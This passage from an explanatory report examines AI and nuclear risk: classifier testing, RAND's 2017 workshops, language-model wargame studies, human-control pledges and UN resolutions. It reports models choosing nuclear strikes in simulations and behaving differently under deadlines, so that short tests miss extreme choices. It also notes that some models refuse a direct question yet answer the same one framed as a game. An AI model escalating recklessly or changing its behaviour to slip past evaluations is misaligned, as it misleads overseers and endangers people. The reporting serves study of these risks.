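Relying on one agency also carries a political risk. On 27 February 2026, three days after the new policy took effect, President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Neither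 side seems to have announced how the review affected the nuclear tests. The order came too late to have caused the policy change, unless Anthropic expected it.

Classified testing of AI has grown since then, but for hacking rather than nuclear risk. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and asks developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the process because the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The nuclear classifier has a milder version of the same weakness, since the NNSA supplied the indicators and then judged whether the classifier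 had applied them correctly.

The article suggests bringing in government-funded research centres that do not depend on AI companies for money, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already work with the security agencies. This might work for nuclear weapons too. A centre with the right clearances could write its own nuclear prompts, including disguised ones, and test the classifier on a realistic mix of conversations, very few of them harmful. It could then publish how often the classifier missed harmful conversations and how often it flagged harmless ones, without publishing the prompts.

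## AI in nuclear command and in simulated nuclear crises

The NNSA's work with Anthropic concerned people who might use a chatbot to acquire a nuclear weapon. Nine states already have nuclear weapons, and AI could affect whether they use them. Arms control and defence specialists were studying that danger years before ChatGPT appeared, and the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about it in December 2025. AI companies have mostly left it out of their safety frameworks.

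### The RAND workshops of 2017

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops for specialists in nuclear security and AI. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports what the participants expected in the years up to 2040. They broadly agreed that advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely but disagreed about how. Some thought nuclear war was too complex for AI to change much. Others wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. A third group expected each side to find ways of fooling the other's AI, which could make war either more or less likely.

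The discussion started from deterrence, in which a nuclear state discourages attacks by being able to strike back even after being hit first. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. AI can therefore be dangerous without controlling any weapon, if it makes a government feel less safe or gives it wrong information.

### How AI could raise or lower the risk

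A crisis might begin with a warning from the satellites and radars that look for missiles. Computers and officers judge whether the signals are real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. Geist and Lohn thought AI might make such systems more reliable, so that leaders would be less likely to retaliate over a false alarm.

AI could also introduce new errors. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out in January 2026 that these systems have little real data for training or testing, so one that does well in simulations may fail in use. As with the nuclear classifier, nearly every alarm would be false because real attacks are rare. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, or launch its missiles in a pattern that the software had learned to classify as safe. An enemy that wrongly believed it had found such a trick might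 also take more risks.

AI might then advise leaders on what to do, and a good adviser could catch human mistakes. Geist and Lohn considered whether a country might share its advisory program with the enemy, so that each side would know what the other would treat as a provocation, though this would also show the enemy how far it could safely go. They worried that officials who had seen a program win war games would trust it too much in a real crisis. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so neither programs nor people have real examples to learn from.

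RSIS adds that a computer's recommendation can look more objective than a person's, and that officers under pressure may rely on it too heavily. An officer who is formally in charge could still approve whatever the computer recommended.

The US military already has plans that could bring AI closer to decisions about nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy to link the armed forces' information systems and use AI to help commanders interpret the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to include nuclear command and control in this network. AI could then shape the information that a president sees, although the strategy does not hand launch decisions to a computer.

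AI could give leaders more or less time to decide how to respond to a nuclear warning, depending largely on how governments use its speed. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. If software analysed a warning faster, leaders could use the time saved to check it or call the other side. RSIS fears instead that rapid recommendations will leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy.

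AI could also help a state find weapons that its enemy has hidden. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that they can move by road or rail, because an enemy can't easily destroy a launcher it can't locate. Suppose that a country has 50 mobile launchers, and that a rival has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 50 is:

0.9⁵⁰ = about 0.5%

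If the rival's chance against each launcher rises to 99%, the result is very different:

0.99⁵⁰ = about 60%

A fairly small technical improvement could therefore turn a hopeless first strike into a tempting one. The country that owns the launchers also can't be sure which figure is more accurate.

Geist and Lohn doubted that better software would be enough to destroy mobile launchers, because a launcher can move while a weapon is on its way. In RAND's model, an attacker firing submarine missiles from ten minutes away needed three to five nuclear warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher, but only one or two if it fired cruise missiles from close by. Geist and Lohn suggested that states could agree to keep such weapons at a distance. AI researchers at the workshops also thought that the launchers' owners could fool the tracking software, which might restore the owners' confidence.

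Fear of AI could do damage even if the software never worked well. Geist and Lohn cited Russia's nuclear-powered undersea drone, which Russian television revealed in 2015, as a response to worries that the United States could destroy Russia's other weapons. They argued that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works. The workshop participants expected the riskiest time to be just after a new capability arrived, while people were still learning how far to trust it.

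### Eight countries run by language models

Geist and Lohn thought AI might play parts of military war games better than people by 2040. Within six years of their report, researchers were putting language models in charge of whole countries in simulated crises, but they had not shown that the models played better than people.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations of eight fictional countries, with one model controlling all eight in each simulation. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and a separate model summarised the consequences. The researchers used three scenarios, which began in a neutral setting, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and ran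 each combination of model and scenario ten times. They told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. In the neutral setting, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and 0.20% of Llama 2's. A version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm chose them about 7% of the time. It once justified an attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." That version was not released to the public, but the difference suggests that safety training made the models much less likely to attack.

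The zero for GPT-4 is less reassuring than it looks. It comes from 30 simulations across the three settings. If GPT-4 had a 9.5% chance of launching at least one nuclear attack in any simulation, the chance of seeing none in 30 would still be:

0.905³⁰ = about 5%

The researchers also scored how far each country escalated, counting a peaceful step as −2, a show of force as 4 and a nuclear attack as 60. All five models escalated at first, and GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral setting rose from about 10 to 26. But a score can be positive even when peaceful actions outnumber hostile ones, because it takes two peaceful steps to cancel out one show of force. Most of the increases between the start and end of the simulations were also not statistically significant.

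All these models are now obsolete. The most useful finding is probably that some of them made extreme choices rarely and unpredictably, so a short test could easily miss those choices.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

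On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

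At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out war was much rarer. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
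| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages for all-out war represent one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 chose lesser but still extreme actions that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

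The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A big enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting damaged both sides' forces, but a player who mainly wanted to win still often had good reason to escalate. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Payne calls this somewhat alarming, but it is less surprising given that the more restrained side lost territory.

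The models were also playing characters. Their instructions described one leader as cautious and worried about looking weak, and the other as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions. This shows that the choice of model mattered, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would have been in another role.

### What simulated play can show

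These experiments are good evidence that a model's behaviour in a crisis can depend on which company made it and how someone describes the situation. A defence ministry that planned to use a model for advice would want to know this, and could use such games to find dangerous patterns in the model's behaviour before an officer encountered them in real life.

Neither experiment can show how likely a real nuclear war is, or how much AI would change that likelihood. In both, the models made the decisions themselves, but Rivera and colleagues thought a model was more likely to advise a person. That person would face losing a city, would also hear from other people, and might ignore the model's advice. Payne writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

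Neither experiment included human players for comparison. Payne describes an earlier study, led by Max Lamparth, that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But experts in a game are not under real pressure either, and the models in that study are now old.

A model may also behave differently when a decision is presented as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A real military tool might not resemble either situation, so it is unclear which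 result better predicts how a model would behave in one.

The newer experiments are at least better at isolating causes. That study changed only the language of the instructions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds or changes single sentences, such as one presenting a crisis as a threat to the nation's survival, and measures how the answers shift. In Payne's work, the storyline changed along with the deadlines.

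### Promises of human control

Governments were reluctant to let computers launch nuclear weapons long before modern AI. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would fire automatically if it lost contact with the country's leaders after an attack. It chose a version that kept a person involved.

In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The following year Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have used a ban on spending to make human control a legal requirement. That Congress did not pass it. The annual defence act of December 2024 included a weaker measure, a statement of US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human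 action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was important because it came from two rivals, but it was not a treaty and had no means of verifying compliance. It also covered only the decision itself, so a president could still decide personally after an AI system had raised the alarm, interpreted it and ranked the options. Britain and France have a broader policy, under which they promise human involvement in the actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out.

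On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, this was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

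The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear state voted for it. RSIS lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first.

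The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that quoted the US agreement with China and Britain and France's own policy. The votes do not prove that these states intend to give up human control, because the resolution asked for more than they had promised and nuclear states generally dislike letting others set rules for their weapons. Their objection about benefits also has some basis, since Geist and Lohn thought better warning systems could make war less likely. But a government could accept those benefits and still publish a policy on human control.

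The disagreement was partly specific to nuclear weapons. The United Nations reported that a broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea also opposed this resolution, but Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained.

The resolution on nuclear command is not legally binding. It put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. RSIS considers this regular discussion the resolution's main achievement. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (April 2026) described the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

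CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia had weakened an agreement on autonomous weapons. The countries left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. Although the talks were not about nuclear command, they make a binding agreement on it look unlikely in the near future.

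### Why AI companies mostly left it out

The simplest reason AI in nuclear command drew less attention is that governments control these systems, and a company can't decide how a state warns its leaders of an attack. Much of the relevant AI is also not a chatbot but software that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures or combines radar signals. It may come from a defence contractor, without any involvement from OpenAI or Anthropic.

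Safety frameworks are also poorly suited to this danger, because their thresholds assume that a more capable model is more dangerous. In nuclear command, a weak model that officers trusted too much could be more dangerous than a strong one. To assess the risk, a company would need to know how a model behaves in a crisis and how people use its advice, and the answers would depend partly on secret military procedures.

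Developers can still test their own models for reckless advice and publish the results. Payne ran such tests without classified information, which counts against the idea that the frameworks left out nuclear command because nobody could study it. Deciding which result should stop a release would be much harder, because even Payne's alarming figures depend heavily on the rules of his simulation.

Companies can also restrict how customers use their models. Rivera and colleagues noted in their January 2024 paper that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had policies against violent, military or other high-risk uses. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use that same month, and Meta opened its models to US defence agencies in November. Refusing a government can be expensive, as Anthropic's dispute in February 2026 showed, and the government may be able to turn to another supplier.

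With these policies, a company could address some nuclear uses without mentioning them in its safety framework. The policies are a weaker form of attention than regular testing, because a rule for customers does not show how the model would behave if someone broke the rule.

The people who knew most about nuclear command worked at places like RAND, university departments of war studies and arms control groups. They mainly advised defence ministries and diplomats, because those were the people who could change nuclear policy. Biosecurity specialists had more reason to approach AI companies because they were worried about chatbots.

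Nuclear specialists were also losing funding. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear policy work in the United States, announced that it would leave the field. An evaluation had found that the foundation was unlikely to reach its main goal, which concerned the materials used in bombs. It was winding down its support as chatbots arrived and AI companies began choosing which risks to test for. Biosecurity groups still had funders such as Open Philanthropy during this period.

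It is hard to tell how much difference MacArthur's departure made, because no large AI company had a safety framework before the foundation announced it, which leaves no earlier period for comparison. More money might have paid for specialists to work with the companies, but it would not have given the companies control over nuclear command. The foundation's reason for leaving suggests that when a problem is hard to make progress on, the community of experts working on it can shrink, leaving fewer people to make it more tractable.

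### AI safety groups that did take it up

Some people concerned with AI safety still worked on nuclear risk. The Future of Life Institute funded research on the effects of nuclear war and, in 2023, released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film about AI in nuclear command. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI and other catastrophic risks, set up a fund for nuclear weapons policy after MacArthur's announcement. Open Philanthropy had funded research since 2017 on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. These efforts suggest that AI safety funders took nuclear war seriously, though much of the money went to nuclear risk in general rather than to AI's part in it.

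People in the two fields also had some direct contact. Seven of the 19 people at RAND's second workshop said they worked in AI, some of them at companies. Geist and Lohn thought the AI specialists who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. Rivera's team included Jacquelyn Schneider, who works on war games at the Hoover Institution.

AI policy researchers also read a good deal of nuclear history, but often to find ideas for governing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how they borrow ideas such as controlling AI by limiting access to essential resources, much as governments try to limit access to uranium and plutonium. Researchers can do this without working on the danger of nuclear war. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* was still urging AI researchers to take a larger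 part in arms control.
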